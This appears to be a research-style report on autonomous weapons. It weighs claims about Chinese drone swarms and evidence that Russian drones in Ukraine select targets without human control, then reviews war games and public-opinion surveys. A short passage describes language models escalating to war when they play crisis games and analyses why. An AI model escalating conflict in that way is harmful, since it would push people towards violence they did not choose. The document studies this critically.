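|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed systems at the 2025 parade | Ground, air and underwater vehicles | Some aircraft are to accompany piloted jets | Nothing that a spectator could see |
| CETC's 48-drone launcher | Video of the test, including drones launched from a helicopter | A CETC swarm chip can plan missions, make "intelligent" decisions and recognise targets | No description of the operator's part |
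| Atlas | Film of a launcher opening and releasing drones | One operator can control up to 96 drones, which avoid collisions by themselves | The operator's part in firing is unspecified |
| The swarm of more than 200 drones | A television report with Xiang's explanation | One person can control it, and the drones divide up reconnaissance and strikes | The drones can continue without contact, but it is unclear whether they may attack |

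Even the CETC entry involves some guesswork. The company announced its chip in 2019, but a journalist thought it was probably inside the launcher's drones.

The number of drones per operator suggests roughly how much control is possible. If each of Atlas's 96 drones found a target and the operator took 5 seconds to approve each attack, the last drone would wait 8 minutes. In a swarm of 200, it would wait almost 17. Lorries on a road would have moved on by then. The operator could keep up only if few drones needed permission at the same time, perhaps because many carried cameras or jammers, or if he approved targets in groups.

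He could also choose the targets before launch. If an officer assigns each of 96 drones to a particular aircraft parked at an airfield, a human is in the loop for every attack, even if the operator does little during the flight. Officers could also send the same swarm to search hills for missile launchers and attack whatever it finds, and it would still be true that one person controls 96 drones.

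Xiang said the drones' anti-jamming software lets them keep operating after they lose contact with their operator, which matters more for the adversary argument than the size of the swarm. "Operating" could mean flying home, continuing to take pictures, finishing an attack that someone has already approved, or choosing new targets. Only the last is the kind of unsupervised attack that Western officials warn about, and the interview doesn't establish that the swarm would carry one out.

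### The Blowfish A3

In 2019 a claim about a small Chinese helicopter drone grew stronger as people repeated it. In May its maker, Ziyan, based in Zhuhai in southern China, described its swarm technology in a statement to a state-run newspaper, which published it as *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (Global Times, 2019). According to the article, up to ten helicopters could take off at the push of a button, avoid one another and fly to a designated target. "Once they receive an order to attack, they will engage the target autonomously," the newspaper wrote. So a person would give the order, and apparently someone would already have designated the target. Ziyan was still developing the Blowfish A3, a two-metre helicopter that can carry a machine gun.

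The sales material for the A3 was vaguer. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) quotes Ziyan's claim that the drone "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including "targeted precision strikes". A buyer could take this to mean that the drone picks its own targets, or only that it flies itself to a target and aims. Army Recognition reported a more specific claim from the sales pitch, that the drones could stay in formation and avoid each other without a signal from the ground. When Ziyan showed the A3 at a Russian air show that August, China Daily's *Weaponized chopper drone debuts at Russian air show* (2019) credited it with "AI-based positioning and aiming systems", which would still allow a person to decide when to shoot.

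On 5 November 2019, US defense secretary Mark Esper said that the Chinese government was exporting some of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East. He also said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for lethal strikes. In the official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, he names neither a manufacturer nor a buyer, and he doesn't say that he believes the advertising. Breaking Defense noted that he stressed the word "advertised".

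Defense One combined the two points, reporting that China was exporting to the Middle East drones advertised as lethally autonomous. Its headline called them "killer robots", and it gave the Blowfish A3 as an example. FlightGlobal's *DoD warns China exporting killer autonomous drones* omitted that the autonomy was an advertised claim and reported that the exported drones "are capable of launching autonomous attacks". Kania, writing the following April, also placed the sales in the Middle East but was more cautious about the manufacturer, writing only that Esper "may have had in mind" a Ziyan product.

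There is little evidence of exports. Greg Allen, a Pentagon official, wrote in February 2019 that Ziyan was negotiating to sell an older model, the Blowfish A2, to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. At the Russian air show, a Ziyan spokesperson told Genty-Boudry (*MAKS 2019*, 2019) that the military version of the A3 should be starting deployment with Emirati forces. This is a salesperson's account of a sale, and it does not mention an autonomous attack mode.

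None of these accounts documents a Blowfish selecting and attacking a target by itself, or the delivery of one that could. That doesn't prove no such attack happened, since a witness would find it hard to tell whether a person had fired. But the evidence shows only that a Chinese company advertised autonomous combat missions in terms loose enough to include unsupervised attacks, which is much less than the headlines claimed. By 2024 Ziyan was promoting the next model, the A4, for mapping, cargo and long-distance flights (Macey, 2024, *Ziyan Unveils Next-Gen Multi-Purpose Unmanned Helicopter*).

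Esper's own example of good practice was similar to what Ziyan had told the Global Times. He imagined AI in an American tank that would scan the horizon, separate civilian trucks from enemy vehicles and swing the gun towards the most urgent threat, before "the man in the loop" decided whether to fire. In both cases a person gives the order and the machine does much of the rest. The difference is how far the person can check the target first, which Ziyan's statement did not address.

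Forecasts from Chinese arms companies deserve the same caution as their brochures. In 2018 Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the state-owned weapons maker NORINCO, predicted battlefields with "no people fighting" as early as 2025, but that year has passed and soldiers are still fighting in Ukraine.

### Whether China is closing the gap

American defence officials have taken Chinese progress seriously for years. In the same speech, Esper said that the PLA was moving "aggressively" to deploy autonomous vehicles and that China hoped to skip past current American technology to the next generation. He also said China was investing in cheap, long-range autonomous submarines.

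Pentagon assessments cited by Probasco and colleagues describe the PLA's "core operational concept" as multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps to identify weak points in an enemy's military systems so that Chinese forces can strike them. The PLA's wider theory of war is to paralyse an opponent by hitting communications, sensors and command posts. This gives the PLA a strong reason to speed up targeting. But the concept doesn't require weapons that choose their own targets, because the targets are mostly equipment and headquarters, many of which officers could select well before an attack.

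The case that China is catching up rests largely on evidence of effort. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the Chinese military spends $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year on AI, roughly the same as American spending in 2020. The comparison is old, and the two countries define AI differently. More recently, Probasco and colleagues found that many PLA requests gave suppliers only three to six months, which suggests the PLA experiments quickly. They argue that American companies' lead in the most advanced AI models doesn't guarantee that American forces will use AI better.

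But *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, argues that the PLA has invested so much in AI swarms and large reconnaissance drones that it is probably drawing skewed lessons from Ukraine and the Middle East. If so, the swarms shown on television may partly reflect what the PLA had already decided to buy. Its engineers also lack some of the data they need. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite radar signatures for recognising targets, and attribute the shortage partly to the PLA's lack of operational experience. Chinese military writers have made similar complaints.

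Testing is another weakness, or at least an unknown. In 2020 Kania found that the PLA had published nothing about how it tests such weapons, and she worried that the race with the United States might lead it to field some that were unsafe. Short deadlines could make this worse, because a company with three months might build a good prototype but is unlikely to test it in snow, smoke and heavy jamming. Fedasiuk and colleagues reviewed papers by PLA units and defence engineers, which reported recognising targets with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but many of the programs had trained on stationary targets seen from above. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2021, but no public figures show how Chinese weapons perform against an enemy who hides and uses decoys.

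Both views may be correct, because a military can buy quickly and still struggle to use what it buys. Poor performance could either strengthen or weaken human control. Officers who distrust the software may insist on approving its targets, as many PLA writers recommend, or their superiors may field it anyway to meet a deadline.

### From capability to rules of use

China already has the technology for unsupervised attacks on one narrow class of target, radars. Fedasiuk and colleagues list the ASN-301, a reverse-engineered copy of the Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting munition that China also bought. If the copy works like the original, the claim that rivals will field less supervised weapons is true for attacks on radars, though Israel had such a weapon first. A radar is an easier target than a truck or a soldier because its transmissions identify it.

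Evidence about more demanding targets is less clear. Since 2011, the PLA's official dictionary has defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. In 2020 Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition, though she thought several came close. The swarms China has shown since then make it more likely that the PLA could field one now, but none of the displays included an attack in which the drones demonstrably chose the targets.

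Chinese designers may want to let commanders choose how much control to keep over a weapon. A senior missile designer at CASIC, a state-owned arms group, said that future cruise missiles would be highly autonomous and that commanders could control them in real time, "use a fire-and-forget mode", or give them new tasks in flight. A tender for such a missile could describe every component accurately without revealing which mode its crews would use in a war.

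The PLA's rules might reveal that, but Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The PLA may have classified rules, leave the matter to each service, or have no settled policy. A Western planner would learn more from an operator training manual on what a swarm must do after losing contact than from another parade. Film of an operator's screen during a live exercise would also help, though the PLA would choose what to film.

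## Recovered weapons and battlefield reports: what Russia has used in Ukraine

Outsiders know more about Russian drones than Chinese ones because many Russian drones have come down in Ukraine, some without exploding. Ukrainian specialists take them apart and publish much of what they find. In 2025 and 2026 they recovered drones that carried a camera and a computer but no radio, so nobody could have controlled them in flight. These drones are the best evidence that a rival of the West has fielded weapons that choose their own targets, although it is less clear how much of the choice the drones make themselves.

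### What a wreck can prove

Investigators first check whether a pilot could have flown the drone by video, which requires an antenna, a modem that uses the mobile phone network, or a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. If it has none of these, nobody could steer it or call it off after launch. But a person may still have chosen its target beforehand, as crews do with cruise missiles, so the missing link doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target. Investigators can just as easily read too much into the other parts.

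| What investigators find | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, modem or cable | Nobody could intervene after launch | Whether a person had already chosen the target |
| An antenna or modem | Somebody could have taken control | Whether anybody did |
| A camera but no video link | The pictures were for the onboard computer | Whether the computer used them to navigate, to find a target, or both |
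| A small, powerful computer | The drone could run image-recognition software | Whether it did |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone could navigate without satellites | How it picked its target |
| Target-recognition software | Which kinds of object it could look for | Whether anyone had switched the software on |
| A log of the flight | What the software detected and when the attack began | Very little, if the log is genuine |

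Most of the confusion about recovered drones comes from their cameras and computers, which may be there to find a target such as a tank or only to help the drone navigate. In a November 2026 investigation, the Molfar Intelligence Institute in Ukraine pointed out that American Tomahawk missiles were already navigating in the 1980s by matching camera pictures to stored images of the ground. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a Ukrainian quadcopter that does the same with a modest processor.

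Watching a drone in flight may not show whether a person or software chose its target. If it circles over a market and then dives, its software may have found the target, or a pilot may have found it through the drone's camera.

### The KUB-BLA and the Lancet

The first claims that Russia had used AI weapons in Ukraine came in March 2022, when photographs of a crashed KUB-BLA circulated. The KUB-BLA is a small loitering munition from ZALA Aero, a company linked to the Kalashnikov arms group. ZALA had advertised that the drone could recognise objects by class and type, and the claims rested largely on that advertising. The photographs could not show whether the drone had chosen a target itself.

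There is more evidence about ZALA's better-known Lancet, which has long been used in combat and has terminal guidance with a human in the loop. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how crews use it. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects the target, and the station passes the coordinates and a picture to the Lancet. One operator said that for the final approach he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job".

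ZALA has also said that the Lancet hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, which might suggest more autonomy. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. Their assessment is more credible because it plays down a Russian claim, even though Ukraine has some interest in making Russian drones sound frightening.

Russian advertising has misled people before. Kronshtadt, once a leading Russian maker of large drones, has promoted swarms since 2021, including one in which an uncrewed jet would direct up to ten small drones. Bondar found no evidence that anybody had fielded one. Ukrainian specialists who examined Kronshtadt's Orion drones found no advanced computers on board.

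### The V2U

The V2U is the first Russian drone whose hardware suggests autonomy beyond terminal guidance. It is a propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kilograms and a range of roughly 40 to 60 kilometres. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day by mid-May. He has inspected recovered V2Us and has since become an adviser to the president.

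Bondar concludes that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". She relies on three kinds of evidence:

1. **Missing parts.** V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network. Those from October and November had no modem or any other means of outside communication.
2. **Computing power.** The drone carries a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer made for robots and similar devices. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program for finding objects in pictures.
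3. **Behaviour.** Ukrainian observers reported V2Us that flew through jamming, picked targets and attacked in groups.

She adds that Russia has kept developing and using the drone despite civilian casualties, though she gives no total.

Her account of the software is a little puzzling. She writes that it recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", but developers normally train YOLOv5 to sort objects into classes. This matters because a drone that targets only objects it classifies as trucks is under tighter limits than one that attacks anything that stands out.

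The V2U's group behaviour is its most striking and least certain feature. Six or seven of the drones fly in formation at different heights, with distinctive marks painted on their wings. Bondar suggests that each drone uses its camera to recognise the others by these marks, but says she can't confirm this. Long War Journal suggested that they might exchange data over Wi-Fi or the phone network. Whichever method they use, drones can hold formation while flying to a target that a person has chosen.

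The best-known attack took place in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, formed a circle, and dived. Bondar treats this as evidence that the drones selected targets by themselves. Long War Journal was more cautious, suggesting that if the drones did choose, their software may have confused civilian vehicles with military ones, or somebody may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian soldiers often drive them.

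Another possibility is that a person was steering. V2Us recovered around that time had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, and a pilot could fly them by video. The versions without a modem date from October, five months later. So the firmest hardware evidence comes from a later version than the one that showed the most dramatic behaviour.

That gap is a good reason for the word "likely". Bondar worked from open sources and interviews, and she notes that finding AI components in a drone doesn't by itself confirm that it operates autonomously. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* warns that there is probably "a lot of nuance" in the Ukrainian assessment. To prove autonomy, investigators would need the mission file from a single drone, to show that nobody had designated a target, along with that drone's attack software and a log of what it detected.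 A laboratory could also play film of a busy road to the recovered computer and see which vehicle it tried to hit.

### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a cruder drone, the Molniya, a plywood aircraft that Russian volunteers first built in garages for about $300 each. Russia launched roughly 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with 400 Lancets. In the ordinary version, the operator locks on to a target and the software follows it by contrast and movement, even if jamming cuts the link. Bondar says the software can't distinguish a tank from a tractor and doesn't have to, because the operator has already chosen the target.

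A version without a control antenna had appeared by the summer of 2026. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) relayed Beskrestnov's warning about it on 3 July. Three days later, about six of these drones flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One hit a wall and exploded, killing two men and a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets.

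The fullest account is *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, by the New York Times reporter Kramer (2026). Ukrainian officials told him that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. The officials had found Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage of drones from this attack and others. The data was not encrypted, so they could read the stored terrain pictures and the code, which they said listed propane tanks among the objects to attack. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

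Outside evidence supports some of this. Kramer's newspaper photographed the computers in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. This is stronger evidence than there was for an earlier Molniya, whose chip no independent laboratory had publicly identified, according to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, notes that the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The account of what the code contains comes only from the Ukrainian officials.

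If the account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon system with the human out of the loop, but its software chose only which object to hit at a petrol station that a person had selected. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes a broader choice, with operators sending the drone to an area to find anything in a category. Kramer's version is closer to the missile seeker that Frank Kendall described in 2016, which searches a few hundred square metres for an armoured vehicle. Russia counts limits on a weapon's area and targets as ways of exercising control, so it could even call this attack supervised.

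People also decided to attack a petrol station in a city. A pilot with the same orders might have seen people sheltering by the wall and steered the drone away, or might have crashed it in the same place. Because the drone had no radio, no pilot had the chance to steer it away.

Beskrestnov has since described much wider searches. At a briefing on 29 October 2026, reported by the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, he said that dozens of autonomous Molniyas were attacking every day around Zaporizhzhia. He said a drone could follow a road and look for lorries or fuel tankers. In another example, quoted by Novyny.LIVE, a drone finds a railway line, follows it to a train and attacks the locomotive. Such a drone would be almost the same as the hypothetical munition that hunts armoured vehicles over 20 square kilometres. But he was partly describing what the drones can do, and he released no wreckage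 or logs for these examples.

### The Geran, and a comparison

The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported a Ukrainian officer's claim in 2025 that a new variant, the MS001, carries this Nvidia computer and identifies targets on its own. Ukrainian intelligence has recorded a Jetson Orin from a Shahed-136, which supports the claim about the computer. In July 2026, Beskrestnov still called full AI automation of Shaheds "only a matter of time", in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). By October, he listed some Gerans among the drones that use AI to navigate and find targets.

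Most Gerans attack fixed sites whose coordinates Russia already knows, so navigation by camera would be enough to explain the computer.

| Weapon | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| KUB-BLA (2022) | The maker's advertising | Unproven |
| Lancet | An operator's account and the way crews choose targets | Terminal guidance |
| Ordinary Molniya | Recovered drones and mass use | Terminal guidance |
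| Geran with onboard AI | A recovered computer and Ukrainian officials' claims | Camera navigation plausible, independent selection unproven |
| V2U, mid-2025 | Computer, modem and a reported group attack | Independent selection possible, but a person could intervene |
| V2U, late 2025 | Computer and no link | Independent selection likely, and nobody could intervene |
| Molniya with AI (2026) | Computer, no link, and code that Ukrainian officials say they read | Independent selection of an object at a place people chose |

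Almost all the technical evidence in the lower half of the table comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and wants its partners to stop the flow of chips. Much of it also comes from one man, Beskrestnov. Long War Journal, Ukrainska Pravda, NV, TechRadar and Glavcom all relied on him, so their articles count for much less than five independent confirmations. He is in a position to know, and his warning to Ukrainians that their drone detectors no longer protect them is useful whether or not it helps Ukraine abroad. But nobody outside Ukraine has checked his figures.

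Russian media have largely not disputed the claims. In September 2026 RT, a Russian state outlet, asked its own experts about Beskrestnov's statement that Russia was ahead, and its headline quoted one as saying that Russia had used such technology for a long time. When the pro-Kremlin newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda reported his later warning, it repeated the defence ministry's claim that Russia strikes only military targets. This coverage adds little evidence, because experts in state media have a strong incentive to agree when a Ukrainian says Russia is ahead.

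### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

Electronic warfare can stop a drone by blocking or falsifying the satellite signals it uses to navigate, or by cutting the link that carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. Both armies jam heavily, and each response to the jamming relies a little more on the drone's software.

Camera navigation replaces satellite navigation. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*, Ukrainian intelligence took the V2U's single GPS module as a sign that Russia had largely given up on satellite navigation there. Terminal guidance then covers the last stretch of the flight, where jamming is often worst. In Ukrainian tests in September 2026, drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot steering. At 100 kilometres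 an hour, a drone would steer itself for about the last 18 seconds.

A drone without any link flies without human control for far longer. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was 14 kilometres from the front line, more than eight minutes of flight at the same speed. But such a drone has no signal to jam or detect. Pilots, whom both armies hunt, also have less reason to be near the front.

Jamming explains why Russia uses camera navigation and terminal guidance, but only partly explains why it lets software choose targets. A propane tank doesn't move, so someone could have marked it on an image before launch. Ukrainian officials describe the Zaporizhzhia attacks as tests, which could explain why the choice was left to software, though Kramer reports that nobody knows why Russia picked petrol stations.

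Cost probably matters too, because once an army has put a camera and a computer on a drone for navigation, getting it to look for fuel tankers is mostly a matter of software. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* doubts that operators will disappear even in the medium term. A drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may make a mistake and threaten civilians or its own side, so he expects a person at least to guide it to the right area. A commander who is losing drones to jamming may worry less about that risk than the engineers do.

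### Ukraine's own drones, and who went first

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine's AI systems helped with navigation, tracking and recognition but typically did not find, select and attack targets by themselves. In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since January, and that a human decides when to use the guidance.

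Some Ukrainian systems go further. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes three drones that flew to a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strike, which is different from choosing the target. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* reports interceptors that hit Shaheds under autonomous guidance, but Shaheds are uncrewed, so this is a familiar kind of air defence.

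Two reports of fully autonomous killing appeared within about a week of each other in August 2026, and they are easy to confuse. Kramer's report was about the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by Gerald Mako in Small Wars Journal, discusses a claim from June that Ukraine tested ten drones in a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and that they killed Russian soldiers.

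The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. In Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, he says the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front and then attacked whatever they found, with no video or other link. Piloted drones were then sent to check the results, which he gave as "a couple of soldiers and one truck". He was not there, and he said the method never came into wider use. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

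| | Ukrainian test | Zaporizhzhia attack |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Around mid-2024 | 6 July 2026 |
| Whose drones | Ukraine's | Russia's |
| Reported deaths | Russian soldiers | Three Ukrainian civilians |
| Who says so | One developer, who was not present | Ukrainian commanders, experts and investigators |
| Outside support | None | Nvidia identified the computers in two similar drones |
| Position of the government that used them | Not confirmed | Says it strikes only military targets |

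Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told Kramer that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system. Meduza says the tests took place in Crimea and that nobody has reported deaths from them.

Ukraine officially limits such weapons, but descriptions of the rule differ. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with a ministry that celebrates AI-guided hits. The Tom's Hardware article *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* more plausibly describes the rule as a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people at that stage, and adds that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it.

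It is doubtful that Russia was the first to let drones kill people without supervision. If Kokhanovskyy is right, Ukraine did so more than six months before the V2U's first known combat use. Beskrestnov's account would still make Russia the first to do it every day. The claim that rivals will field less supervised weapons depends only on that daily use, and for Russia the claim now looks more likely true than not.

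The order matters more for the claim that Western restraint would make no difference to rivals. Both armies seem to have loosened their control because they faced the same jamming, not in response to each other's rules. That gives some support to the claim in Russia's case, at least during a war like this one. Ukraine is harder to fit into the adversary argument. It has the strongest military reasons of any country to stop requiring human approval, yet in 2026 it still had a formal ban, even if it had tested what the ban prohibited.

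### Cables, relays and human pilots

Russia has spent money on a large scale to keep pilots connected to their drones, which it would have little reason to do if it simply wanted to get people out of its weapons. Fibre-optic drones carry video and commands through a cable that jammers can't block, and a person flies them all the way to the target. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) treats the cable and the autonomous Molniya as two solutions to the same problem. Ukraine uses fibre-optic drones too, and one with a 20-kilometre spool came third in a ranking of Ukrainian strike drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *No radio signal, no way to jam it*.

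Russia has also extended its radio links. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Discovered a Drone Likely to Serve as a Repeater* describes a recovered drone that probably relayed signals to Molniyas and Lancets. NV's *Russian forces link Gerbera and Molniya drones in new strike tactic* covers Beskrestnov's July 2026 report of the first known case of a Molniya controlled through another drone, a Gerbera.

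This suggests that Russia's army will use whatever gets through the jamming. A cable adds weight and limits range, so pilots may keep flying the short missions while software takes over the longer ones. This willingness to use either counts against Robert Work's idea that authoritarian states are naturally drawn to full automation, but there is still evidence that Russia also launches drones that nobody can call off.

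Human control of Russian drones has not protected Ukrainian civilians. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in the Kherson region, whom they could see through live video. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects*, an unnamed medical facility near Pokrovsk attributed 70 per cent of injuries among soldiers and civilians to drones flown by video along the roads. Kendall expected adversaries to automate because they cared less about killing civilians, but Russian forces in Kherson showed how little they cared with a human in the loop for every attack. A rule requiring human approval does very little to protect civilians from an operator who wants to hit them.

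### Garages, laws and Nvidia

Russia develops military AI through both state planning and improvisation. Its national strategy, updated in 2024, acknowledges that the country is not competing with the United States and China to build the most advanced models. Russian developers instead adapt foreign ones, including America's Llama and China's Qwen. The defence ministry watches what volunteers and private firms build and pays to mass-produce what works, as it did with the Molniya. It has set up Rubicon, a centre that fights with drones and trains others to use them, and in 2025 it created a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems.

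This way of working may affect human control, because engineers trying to get past a jammer could remove a modem without anyone in Moscow deciding on a policy about autonomous weapons. A draft AI law that the government published in March 2026 wouldn't stop them. It would tighten state control over civilian systems from September 2027, but it exempts defence and security.

Russian drones recovered in Ukraine contain many foreign chips, although Putin has said that defence must rely exclusively on Russian AI. Bondar counted 705 AI-relevant components in the Ukrainian database of recovered Russian drones. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of all the components, though foreign chips reach Russia mainly through China. Bondar included every processor that could in theory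 run AI, so the figures don't show how many drones actually used it.

Russia's dependence on foreign chips limits it less because it does not need rare or expensive ones. A Jetson Orin costs from $249 and is sold to students. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resellers do. If Russia had put one in each of the 2,200 Molniya-2s it launched in September 2025, the computers would have cost about $550,000 at the retail price. Resellers surely charge more, and tighter controls could delay deliveries or push Russia towards weaker processors. But even at several times the retail price, each computer would cost a small fraction of the price of a Lancet drone, which is about $50,000.

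## War games and surveys: how people respond to a rival's autonomous weapons

Russia now launches drones that nobody can call off, so how people react to a rival's autonomous weapons has become a practical question. Researchers have studied it through war games and surveys. In the war games, players command opposing forces in an invented crisis while researchers record what they do. In the surveys, people say whether they would support such weapons, sometimes after hearing that a rival already has them.

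### RAND's war game

RAND used a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an early study of how AI might affect crises between conventional forces. Players could choose how autonomous their systems were, and they used that choice to signal resolve to the other side.

Apart from concerns about speed and jamming, commanders may loosen human control to put pressure on the enemy. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other driver to swerve. Similarly, a commander who takes people out of the loop may hope the enemy will back down because nobody is left who could decide to hold fire. But the enemy has to know about the change, and a software setting can't be seen from outside. If both commanders try this, neither side has anyone who can decide to hold fire.

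The speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation, in which a player's deliberate moves made the conflict worse in a way the player had not intended. RAND's result is better evidence of this danger than Altmann and Sauer's mispriced textbook because it came from people managing a simulated military crisis, but it is only one game. Even if only one such game in 20 escalated inadvertently, RAND could have happened to run that one. A single game also doesn't show whether the same players would have escalated with a person approving every attack.

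A fair test would repeat the same crisis many times and require human approval in half of the games. It would need a lot of players, because if 6 of 20 games escalated with human approval and 12 of 20 without it, the difference could still be due to chance.

RAND's other findings are tentative, and two are hard to reconcile. Crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, yet replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. It called the study exploratory and recommended further games with other scenarios.

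### What other games measure

War games can also test whether autonomous weapons bring an important military advantage, though the result depends heavily on the rules. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) added remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles to a commercial tabletop game, changing its rules and the statistics that decide who wins an engagement. Players can learn from such a game how they might use a robot vehicle, but it can't show that the real vehicle would win, because the researchers set how often the vehicle in the game hits its targets.

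*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) reports on an Atlantic Council game about a war over Taiwan in which American forces had long-range underwater drones. The drones were promising for surveillance before the war, dealing with mines and swarming attacks in narrow passages, but they were vulnerable in the shallow water of the Taiwan Strait. Garlauskas concludes that large numbers of them would be useful but not decisive. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so underwater drones are among the weapons hardest to keep under constant supervision. But the main findings don't show how much worse the drones would do if a person had to approve each attack.

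### When the players are machines

Some researchers now use AI players, which can play the same crisis hundreds of times at little cost. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), which gives the answer "We Don't Know" in its headline, describes such a game between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, that have a long and fierce border dispute.

Several things could make a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, escalate when it plays Red. It learns from text that includes many novels, histories and strategy papers in which crises turn into wars. Its developers then train it to follow instructions, which may make it too willing to act out an aggressive role. The researchers' prompt may also suggest that Red is ruthless, or the list of permitted moves may contain more ways to escalate than to back down. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one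 at a time.

A war game in which an AI model plays the Chinese or Russian side would not show what a real commander would do. The model makes the decisions that its training and prompt make likely. Unlike a commander, it has no superior who might arrest it, no classified information about its own forces and no soldiers to lose. Running more games doesn't solve this problem. If a model escalates in 240 of 300 games, its estimated escalation rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 points, but that estimate applies only to that model playing that game.

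The results would matter more directly if an army used the same model to advise its officers. If the PLA gets the DeepSeek-based command system it has asked for, tests of DeepSeek could show whether it tends to recommend escalation, but not whether officers would accept its advice.

### Horowitz's experiment

The first surveys on the subject asked fairly simple questions. In 2013, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines make lethal targeting decisions. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40 per cent of the whole sample who were strongly opposed, and that 53 per cent supported the new campaign for a ban.

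*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) reports an experiment on how political arguments affect public opposition to autonomous weapons. Some respondents answered a question without any context, while others first read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Without context, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

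He has said that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology, according to a student newspaper's report of a talk (the Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Later polls suggest this is an exaggeration.

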